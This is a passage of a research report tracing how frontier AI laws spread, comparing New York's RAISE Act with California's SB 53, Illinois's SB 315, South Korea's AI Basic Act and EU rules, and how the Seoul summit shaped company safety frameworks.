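The draft is close to doubly decisive evidence because it shows that the amended law started as a copy of SB 53. Even if a lobbyist suggested the substitution, New York's text came from California's.

### The New York text before and after

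| Subject | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework covering ten topics | Frontier AI framework covering the same ten topics in the same order |
| Harm to people | "Critical harm": 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 | As in SB 53 |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in annual revenue | As in SB 53 |
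| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computation cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Transparency report for each new model | Not required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
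| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Yes | None |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that amended the act, shares 34 consecutive words with SB 53 in its definition of catastrophic risk. The match ends where S. 8828 has "fifty" and SB 53 has "50".

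The ten opening findings in New York's law also follow ten of California's sixteen in the same order. Both laws give wildfire forecasting as an example of what AI could do, a more obvious choice for California than for New York. New York left out the two findings that mention California's expert group and its report, as well as one about whistleblowers, whom the New York law does not protect.

New York's law also contains an error that appears to come from adapting SB 53. Its confidentiality clause cites section 1421 as the source of developers' duty to report the risks of models used inside a company, but that duty is in section 1422. SB 53 puts the duty in the earlier of the two corresponding sections, so New York's drafters probably moved it and forgot to update the reference.

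Governor Hochul replaced the bill's entire text, including the parts where California's law was stricter, which suggests that she wanted the same law as California or needed a finished text quickly. Most of her changes made the bill weaker, but lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 brought more risks within it, and she added a transparency report that the legislature had not asked for. If she had only wanted to soften the bill, she could have deleted the ban on dangerous releases, cut the fines and left the rest alone.

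The revenue threshold could matter more in practice. A start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training but has few customers would have had to publish a safety protocol under the June text. The amended law does not require it to have a framework, but it must still publish transparency reports and disclose incidents.

### What New York kept

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and a requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they "approach" them.

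The change of verb may have little effect. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck notes that the same detailed requirements follow either verb.

New York lawmakers kept their 72-hour reporting deadline, which is faster than California's, but replaced their definition of an incident with California's narrower one. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of a model if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law counts a theft only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe.

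The new office can write its own rules, a power that California's law does not give its agency. Large developers must also register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay towards its costs. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities and limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

### Why New York copied

Hochul can't have learned from SB 53's results, because the law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two weeks after she signed the RAISE Act. She could have learned about the politics of SB 53, since another Democratic governor had signed it and large developers were preparing to comply.

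Governor Hochul's approval memorandum gives a different reason. It objects that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The quoted passage does not mention California. The objection has some basis, because the June text asked for "reasonable" protections while SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover. But it can't explain why she cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

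When Hochul announced the law, she said it built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes her statement. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, had already told reporters during the negotiations that if New York matched California, the two states would have created a national standard.

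Hochul may have adopted this explanation only after the deal. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that she never publicly explained the shift towards SB 53. They suspect she thought California's approach was less likely to provoke the industry.

At least one company, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied for lighter rules in both New York and California. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that a group backed by the firm had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. The firm had also worked to weaken SB 53 in California, according to Route Fifty. A political fund backed by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores the week Hochul proposed her rewrite.

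None of this shows that the money changed Hochul's mind. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that the fund had "scared her", but called this a gut reaction. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, but a spokesperson would have said so even if they had. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, so she had political money to consider on both sides.

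Lapowsky's sources gave another reason to doubt the lobbying explanation. They said that Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If they are right, Hochul did not simply adopt the local industry's position. But these sources disliked the rewrite, and Samuels publicly supported aligning the two laws.

Federal pressure may have contributed too, though the only evidence for this is timing. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Hochul sent back her rewrite on 9 December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Trump had already announced the order by then, and he signed it two days later. A law that matched California's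 would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork of differing state laws.

A desire for uniform rules fits the evidence best, because it explains both why Hochul replaced the entire text and what she said afterwards. Lobbying may still be why she wanted uniformity, since companies that must follow SB 53 anyway have an interest in getting other states to use the same rules.

### Whether New York would have had a law anyway

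SB 53 clearly changed the content of New York's law. Without it, Hochul might still have demanded lower fines and clearer duties, but her staff would have had to write those provisions themselves, and they would have been very unlikely to write the same findings about wildfires.

It is much harder to say whether New York would have had a law at all without SB 53. The legislature had already passed its bill, so the answer depends on what Hochul would have done with it. She might have vetoed it, which would mean New York has a law because of SB 53, or she might have accepted something closer to the June text, which would mean SB 53 mainly weakened New York's law. According to MultiState's account of the negotiations, she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused her rewrite, but she did so when SB 53 was already available, so the threat doesn't show what she would have done without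 it.

The distinction also affects who deserves credit or blame. The claim that California supplied most of New York's final text is about as well established as such a claim can be. The claim that California led New York to regulate frontier AI is unsupported for the legislature's decision and uncertain for the governor's signature.

### Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the act as substantially modelled on the Californian and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same 34-word passage in its definition of catastrophic risk, with the number written as "50", as in California's law. The numeral is weak evidence about which state Illinois copied, since legislatures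 have their own conventions for writing numbers.

The shared definition can't settle the matter either, because both older laws have it. The revenue threshold has the same problem. Provisions that differ between California and New York are more useful:

- Illinois sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same two figures, but California stops at $1 million.
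- Illinois requires companies to have internal channels for whistleblowers. California does too, but New York's amended law says nothing about whistleblowers.

Illinois therefore probably drew on both laws. The evidence that it drew on New York's is weaker than the evidence for the shared template, because higher fines for repeat violations are common and $3 million is a round number. The timing is consistent with borrowing from New York, whose amendments had been public since January.

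Davis Wright Tremaine also lists a ban on local AI regulation among the features that distinguish Illinois. California's SB 53 has a narrower ban, which overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois may have taken the idea from California and extended it.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an annual outside audit, but Illinois may not have invented the requirement. SB 1047 would have required audits too, as would another Illinois bill, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Didech's bill would require companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan, wording that also appears in SB 53. Its audit clause may therefore have originated in Illinois while the text around it came from California.

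New York is another possible source of Illinois's audit requirement. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says that the original RAISE Act required annual audits and protected whistleblowers. The text that passed in June 2025 has neither provision, so Cooley may have been describing an earlier version of the bill. If that version did require audits, Illinois legislators could have borrowed the requirement after New York had dropped it. Anyone comparing only the enacted laws would conclude that the requirement was new.

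There is less evidence about why Illinois legislated. In Dougherty's article, Pritzker says Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but were unwilling to. He could have said that whether or not California had acted. The earlier laws may have made the bill easier to pass, since legislators could point out that companies already had to meet most of its requirements. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill had broad support from both parties, so simple imitation of other Democratic states is a less complete explanation.

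### Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

In February 2026 Phillips-Robins and Singer reported that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlapped with SB 53. AEI, a think tank that favours limited government, published *Regulating the Frontier* in late October 2026. It lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws, not Michigan, Utah or Massachusetts.

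Bills that have not become law are also useful evidence. A Michigan bill written before September 2025 could not have been a response to SB 53's enactment, but it could have drawn on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. If a later version replaced "safety and security protocol" with "frontier AI framework", or replaced a computing-cost threshold with the $500 million revenue test, California's law would be the likely reason. The same comparison would work for Massachusetts.

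Utah would be especially informative because Republicans control its government. All three states that have enacted these laws had Democratic governors and legislatures, so their shared politics could explain why they acted. A Utah law with California's definitions would weaken that explanation.

### What California borrowed

SB 53 itself drew on earlier sources, most clearly SB 1047, a vetoed bill that Gluck calls a prior version of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and the idea of a written safety plan but dropped the ban on dangerous releases.

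SB 53's findings also name the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto and state that the expert group behind it "recommended sound principles". The law's emphasis on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting matches the report's recommendations, though the findings don't show which clauses came from it. New York copied several of SB 53's findings but left out the two that name the Californian experts, so a reader of New York's law alone could not tell where the copied findings came from.

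The RAISE Act and SB 53 share some wording, probably because both drew on SB 1047. Both define a safety plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and their definitions of a model weight are nearly identical. SB 1047 already had that phrase and that definition. California may still have borrowed from New York, since the RAISE Act passed before California added the framework duties to SB 53.

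A better candidate is the required contents of an incident report. New York's June 2025 text requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. SB 53 requires the same three things in the same order, then adds whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's amended law requires all four.

This list may have travelled from New York to California and back, but the evidence that New York influenced California is weak. American court rules also use the phrase "short and plain statement", and an older Californian draft might contain the list. Nothing else distinctive about New York's June text, such as its rule on smaller models trained from larger ones, appears in SB 53. Researchers could check for New York's influence by reading every version of SB 53 in order.

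### The records that are missing

| Claimed influence | Support | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 shaped the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 | Strong | The sponsors' first drafts and notes |
| SB 53 led New York's legislature to act | Contradicted by the dates | Nothing further needed |
| SB 53 led Hochul to sign instead of vetoing | Uncertain | Her staff's advice from before and after September 2025 |
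| SB 53 shaped New York's amended text | Very strong | Only the question of who proposed the substitution is open |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act shaped Illinois's text | Strong for the shared template, moderate for New York's separate contribution | Every version of SB 315 and the drafting file |
| The earlier laws led Illinois to legislate | Weak | Interviews with the sponsors and Pritzker's staff |
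| The RAISE Act shaped SB 53 | Weak | Californian drafts from before and after June 2025 |

Whoever prepared Hochul's rewrite would be the most useful person to interview in New York. That person could say when the work began, who suggested using SB 53, and whether the office had considered other texts. If the work began soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the advertisement against Bores can't have prompted it. Calendars and emails from the governor's office could confirm the date, and lobbying records could show which companies met her staff before then.

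The same people may also have worked on several of these laws. The Californian bill analysis lists three organisations as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. If one of them also gave text to legislators in New York or Illinois, the wording would still come from California's law, but the organisation would have passed it on. Interviewers should ask the Illinois sponsors who first showed them the Californian text, and whether the same person suggested the audit.

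## Whether European Union AI rules shaped laws elsewhere

Claims that the European Union shaped foreign AI laws cover many countries, few of which have records as good as the dated, single-language drafts that New York's negotiators left. People usually call the EU's influence on foreign laws the Brussels effect, a name the law professor Anu Bradford introduced in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

### Through companies and through governments

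Bradford calls it the de facto effect when a company changes a product to satisfy EU law and then sells the same version everywhere because separate versions would cost more. No other government has to act. The de jure effect is when other governments adopt laws like the EU's.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the company route:

- The consumer market is too large for global companies to leave.
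- Regulators have the skill and power to enforce rules.
- Politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
- Companies can't easily divide their production between markets.

The last condition suggests that rules about how models are trained should spread more than rules about what users are told. If a developer has to change how it trains a large model for Europe, it would need to train a second model to keep selling the old kind elsewhere. But it can tell users in Europe that they are talking to a chatbot, without telling users elsewhere, at almost no cost.

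Bradford gives reasons why other governments might adopt EU rules, but doesn't list the conditions under which they would. Companies that already comply with EU law may lobby their own governments to impose similar rules on local rivals. EU rules are also easy to copy because they are detailed, exist in many languages and often come with technical help.

Companies may follow EU rules in every country where they sell, which makes products alike while leaving laws different, so comparing statutes can't detect this kind of influence. Companies that already comply may also lobby other governments to adopt similar rules. Researchers can check this explanation against dates, since companies must start complying before they have this reason to lobby.

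### Predictions from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected both routes to work for parts of the Act. They thought voluntary copying was the most likely way for its rules to spread among governments. They also considered promotion through international bodies, lobbying by companies that already complied, and pressure such as trade conditions.

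| Prediction in 2022 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply some duties for high-risk systems worldwide | Not yet testable, because the EU has postponed those duties |
| Other governments will borrow the duties for high-risk systems | South Korea has similar duties |
| Some liberal democracies may also copy the EU's bans | South Korea has no bans |
| A US federal law on EU lines is unlikely | The United States has no such law, and its government opposes many state AI laws |
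| American rules are unlikely to spread as the EU's do | An American threshold for powerful models has spread widely |

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the company route to be strongest for high-risk systems such as medical devices and software that manages workers. The European Commission had estimated that the rules would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing such systems, and a study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17 per cent. Much of that is a one-off cost, so a company that has already documented a system for Europe would save little by withholding the documents elsewhere.

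The duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, nobody can observe whether companies also follow them outside the EU.

Lobbying by companies that already complied with EU rules is also an unlikely explanation for South Korea's AI law, which passed in December 2024, before any company had to meet the EU's high-risk duties. Two months later, industry speakers at a parliamentary hearing complained about the Korean law, and Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports a call for a grace period of two to three years. Companies that wanted their rivals to share the cost of EU rules would have supported the law and asked for prompt enforcement.

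Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a similar law abroad would not by itself show a Brussels effect. They recommended checking dates and tracing specific pathways of influence, and noted that a bill can affect other countries before it passes.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* describes it as modelled on the EU's AI Act.

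Korean officials had access to the EU text. In April 2024 the science ministry set up an expert committee to discuss AI law, and Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reported that the committee would review the EU AI Act. The claim of copying therefore passes a hoop test, since Korea could not have copied a text its officials had not seen. But Korean legislators had been discussing an AI law since 2021, the year of the Commission's proposal, and the final Korean Act merged 19 bills.

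Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* compares the two laws. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds details from the decree that implements the Korean law.

| Subject | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with special duties | "High-risk" systems | "High-impact" AI in 11 areas |
| Main duties for those uses | Risk management, documentation, transparency, human oversight | Risk management, documentation, explanations, human oversight |
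| Effects on fundamental rights | Some organisations must assess them | Operators must make efforts to assess them |
| AI-generated content | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Banned uses | Several | None |
| Threshold for the most powerful models | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Maximum fine | 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The laws are most alike in which uses they regulate and what duties they place on operators, and differ most in how much they forbid and how severe their penalties are. Some of the similarities are weak evidence of copying. Choi notes that the Korean definition of an AI system resembles both the EU's and the OECD's, so the OECD may be a common source. California passed a law in 2018 requiring some bots to identify themselves, and Siegmann and Anderljung said that if such duties spread, "California effect"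 would be a better name than "Brussels effect".

Just before the Act passed, Lee Hae-min, the legislator who proposed the term "high-impact AI", told Asia Business Daily that South Korea needed a law between Europe's and America's (*Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*). Lee conceded that "high-impact" and "high-risk" cover much the same industries, but called the Korean term a more developed version that also protects people who never use the system, such as a celebrity whose voice trained a model. Lee said "you cannot regulate imagination" when asked about the lack of bans.

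Lee had reason to stress the law's originality, so the concession about industries deserves some weight. The reply about bans suggests that legislators knew the European model included them and deliberately left them out.

Choi writes that the Act drew on both the European and American approaches. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act and social security, also calls it a blend of the two that leans towards promoting industry. The draft decree of September 2025 moved further from the European approach. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree put industry so far ahead of regulation that the law's regulatory functions became "largely symbolic".

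Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that South Korean officials called their safety duties for the most powerful models a world first. That is true only if the EU and California don't count because neither is a country. The EU put such duties into law in June 2024, and California's took effect three weeks before South Korea's. Official claims of originality like this one are poor evidence that a country developed its rules independently.

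South Korea probably took much of the plan for its high-impact AI rules from the EU. It might have passed an AI law anyway, because much of its Act supports start-ups, data centres and research, which the government wanted for its own reasons. Comparing the 19 original Korean bills with successive European drafts would show when the European elements entered the Korean text.

### Brazil and New Zealand

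In Brazil, the legislator who steered an AI bill through the lower house said the EU's efforts were the main inspiration for proposed changes to the bill. Yet Siegmann and Anderljung describe a bill that left AI to existing regulators in each sector and created no AI-specific rules, so a search for provisions matching the EU's would have found little. The EU may have helped put AI on the Brazilian agenda without shaping the bill's text, or the legislator may have mentioned Europe to give the bill prestige.

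In April 2022 Brazil's Senate asked a commission to write a new AI proposal, and the commission planned to explicitly consider the EU's approach. If its drafts contained European risk categories that the lower house's bill had lacked, those categories probably entered the proposal through the commission's work.

New Zealand's Aotearoa AI Principles of 2020 are a clearer case, because they state that they drew on the Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. This is good evidence of European influence, but only on voluntary principles, which are much easier to adopt than legal duties.

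### The data protection precedent

Much of the confidence in a Brussels effect for AI comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) cites the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who counted 162 national data privacy laws and 20 bills in 2023.

That total is weak evidence of how many laws the GDPR caused. It includes the laws of the EU's 27 members, which have to apply the GDPR, and many of the other 135 laws are in countries that had privacy laws before 2018. Researchers could get a better count by separating new laws from amended ones and looking for features that older laws lacked, such as a right to move personal data from one service to another.

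The GDPR also gave governments a reason to copy it that the AI Act does not. Companies can send personal data from the EU to another country without special authorisation if the Commission judges that country's protection adequate. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that many smaller nations adopted rules that met this standard. They considered similar pressure implausible for AI because they did not expect the AI Act to reward equivalent foreign laws. A forecast based on the spread of privacy laws is therefore likely to overstate how widely other countries will copy the AI Act.

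China's 2021 privacy law borrowed selectively from the GDPR, giving citizens similar protection against companies but none against the state. China has also copied EU rules on chemicals, toys and competition. But it adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in early 2022, more than two years before the AI Act became law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this head start made China less likely to copy the EU on AI.

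### The path of the compute threshold

South Korea's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations matches American rules rather than European ones. The figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, then in California's vetoed SB 1047 and later laws in California and New York. The Korean Act set no number, and the science ministry chose 10<sup>26</sup> when it wrote the decree.

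The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to CSIS, European negotiators were working on their chapter about powerful models when the order appeared, and used the order's threshold as a benchmark. If so, the EU took the idea from the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected American rules to be less strict than the EU's, and so doubted that they would spread. Strictness matters when companies decide which version of a product to sell, but a government in a hurry may copy a definition because it is available.

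A matching threshold is useful but far from conclusive evidence of copying, because anyone who wants to regulate models by computing power will probably choose a power of ten near the amount used to train the largest models of the day. If an independent drafter is equally likely to choose any of four such numbers, and a copier keeps the original number 90 per cent of the time, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6. A match also doesn't show whether South Korea took the number from the order, from California or from general discussion. The ministry had its own reason to choose the higher figure, since it wanted to promote the industry and 10<sup>26</sup> covers fewer models.

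The EU could have taken the idea from the order and lowered the figure to cover more models, so a different number doesn't prove independence either. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. On those estimates, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one. European drafts from before and after October 2023 could show whether the negotiators changed their measure in response to the order.

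Even a shared mistake about the threshold might be weak evidence of copying. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, but both CSIS and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describe it as a number per second. The abbreviation FLOPs is easy to misread this way, so two drafters could make the same mistake independently.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and South Korea adopted the number afterwards. By then it had become a convention that a drafter could follow without having any particular law in mind.

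### Shared authors or European influence

CSIS argues that the same experts, companies and campaign groups shaped rules on frontier AI everywhere. That argument doesn't cover rules on high-risk uses, so it could be right even if South Korea borrowed its duties for high-impact AI from the EU.

Rishi Bommasani is the clearer case of overlap, because he worked on both the EU's Code of Practice and California's expert report. The report came out in June 2025 and the final Code in July, so neither could have been originally modeled on the other's finished text. Earlier drafts of either could have influenced the other.

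Yoshua Bengio may have brought the idea of outside audits from California to Brussels. He supported SB 1047, which would have required them, and then chaired the risk mitigation group for the Code, which requires outside evaluation of models with some exceptions. CSIS reports his view that companies should not "grade their own homework". But his support for the bill doesn't show that he helped write it, and other people had also called for audits. Comparing his proposals to the working group with its drafts would show how much of the Code's requirement came from him.

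The lists of risks fit CSIS's argument fairly well. The American bills and the EU Code all cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which safety researchers discuss everywhere. Only the Code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are more distinctively European concerns. If American legislators had worked mainly from the EU's text, at least one bill would probably have included some of those concerns. But legislators might instead have read the EU's list and removed whatever seemed to have no chance of passing.

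Reporting deadlines are slight evidence of European influence. California went from 72 hours in SB 1047 to usually 15 days in SB 53, and the Code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. The change brought California closer to Europe, but 15 days is a common enough deadline that legislators could have chosen it independently. The 72-hour deadline may also have come from Europe, because the GDPR uses it for data breaches, but CSIS notes that rules on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure sometimes use it too.

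CSIS found that legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, then later removed the requirement. Its source would be especially useful to investigate. It could be SB 1047, the June report that Bommasani co-wrote, or the Code. The Code exempts a company from outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. If the July version of SB 53 had the same two exceptions, the Code or its drafts would be the likely source. If it followed the report's recommendations instead, shared authors would be the more likely explanation.

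If the laws are similar because the same people helped write them, matching provisions should appear wherever those people worked and resemble what they had written before. If the EU was the source, foreign laws should also contain compromises that came from bargaining in Brussels and that no outside expert had proposed. Matching provisions should be more common in countries that trade heavily with the EU, and they should change after the European text changes.

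### Who else postponed

The EU's postponement lets researchers check whether governments that supposedly follow the EU's AI rules also change their own when the EU changes its rules. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

South Korea did not follow the EU, and its government put its whole AI Act into force on schedule two months after the Commission's proposal, as MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) reported. Amendments to the Act took effect on 21 July 2026, six days before the EU's own amendments, but Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) describes measures to encourage public bodies to buy AI products and to support people at risk of being left behind. In August, the EU gained the power to penalise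 providers of general-purpose models. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reported that people in the Korean industry expected this to have little extra effect at home, where the Korean law was already fully in force.

Some Korean politicians called for a delay before the Commission did. In April 2025 a group of legislators proposed postponing Articles 31 to 35 for three years so that the country could concentrate on promoting its industry, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). Those articles include the duties for the most powerful models and for high-impact uses, so the bill went beyond the EU's later delay of its high-risk duties. MLex's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* later quoted a ruling-party legislator who expected no early review of the bill.

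The Korean government decided to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Its stated reason was to "prioritise promotion over regulation", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. If it had cited the EU's delay or missing European technical standards, the wait would be much better evidence that it was following the EU.

South Korea's decision to go ahead is evidence against continuing dependence on the EU, but it is little help in tracing where the original text came from, because a government can copy a law and ignore later changes to it. South Korea also had less to postpone, since its maximum fine is so small.

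One country is too few for a proper test. Researchers could list the governments that journalists or drafters described as following the AI Act before November 2025. They could then record which ones later delayed similar duties and why. They would also need a comparison group of countries whose AI laws do not resemble the EU's. If both groups delayed at the same rate, the likely cause would be something they shared, such as pressure from industry or fear of falling behind the United States and China.

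## Summits, company safety frameworks and the European Code of Practice

A legislature needs months or years to change a law, but a company can publish or rewrite a safety framework as soon as its managers agree. Companies should therefore respond faster than governments to a summit, a rival or the threat of regulation. Some accounts credit the Seoul summit for the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025, and others credit Anthropic.

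### Who published when

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. On 27 October, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, six companies published descriptions of their safety practices at Britain's request. Anthropic was still the only company with a framework in the later sense, so most of these documents were not frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks the first wave.

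At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, according to the text released by the UK Government. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies have signed since Seoul, for a total of twenty.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve companies that published frameworks, apparently in order of publication, and all of them are signatories. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that over half of the frameworks had come out that year. METR had already counted all twelve by March, so at least seven companies must have published between January and March 2025.

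| Companies | Signed the Seoul commitments | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | May 2024, before the summit |
| Magic, Naver | Yes | Later in 2024 |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | Yes | January to March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Yes | Related documents only |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Yes | None by December 2025 |
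| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | No | None by December 2025 |

IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

The count of twelve may be out of date by late 2026. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, repeated the figure in June. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described new and fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but all five were already among the twelve. If Mistral or another signatory has published a framework since then, it would be weak evidence of Seoul's influence, because companies now also have legal reasons to write one.

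### What the Seoul deadline changed

The 2024 Seoul summit can't have caused the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. Its effect on Google DeepMind's framework is less clear, because the company published it before anyone signed the summit's commitments but may have wanted it ready for the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the summit, which is wrong for these three.

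That leaves nine frameworks that Seoul could have caused. Two appeared in the seven months after the summit, seven in the three months around the deadline, and none in the nine months after that. If each company had been equally likely to publish in any month from June 2024 to December 2025, the chance of at least seven of the nine falling in those three months would be about 1 in 15,000. The true probability is higher because the companies watch each other and their decisions are not independent, but chance is still a very unlikely explanation.

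The French hosts probably don't deserve much of the credit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes organisations hastily arranging their own sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris because the official programme left almost no room for discussing risk. The companies seem to have been responding to the deadline they had agreed to at Seoul.

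The burst doesn't show how many frameworks exist because of Seoul, since companies could have brought forward or held back documents they meant to publish anyway. Companies published three frameworks in the nine months up to the summit. At that pace they would have published about six more by the end of 2025, but they published nine. As a rough estimate, then, Seoul added about three frameworks and changed the timing of others. The true number could be higher, because the companies keenest to publish had probably already done so and the pace might have slowed without Seoul. It could also be lower, because rapid advances in AI and the EU's planned rules requiring a framework might have led companies to publish more anyway.

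Selection is another problem, because signing was voluntary and companies already planning a framework had less to lose by promising one. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit, so they could keep out anything they didn't want to do. Signing would then predict publication even if signing had no effect. But eight signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline, so some companies signed without being ready to publish.

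Researchers would normally deal with selection by comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but there are almost no such companies here because nearly all the large Western developers signed. The non-signatories in the table are all Chinese. They joined a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, which Zhang and colleagues describe, and none is among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published frameworks. But the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul haven't published frameworks either, so the non-signatories' lack of frameworks may have more to do with being Chinese than with not signing.

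Even if we ignore nationality, the numbers are too small to show that signing made a difference. Of the 17 signatories without a framework at the time of the summit, nine published one by December 2025, compared with none of the four non-signatories. If signing had no effect, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that all nine publishers were signatories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that did not sign, released a similar framework in July 2025, with "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, as a model for other developers.

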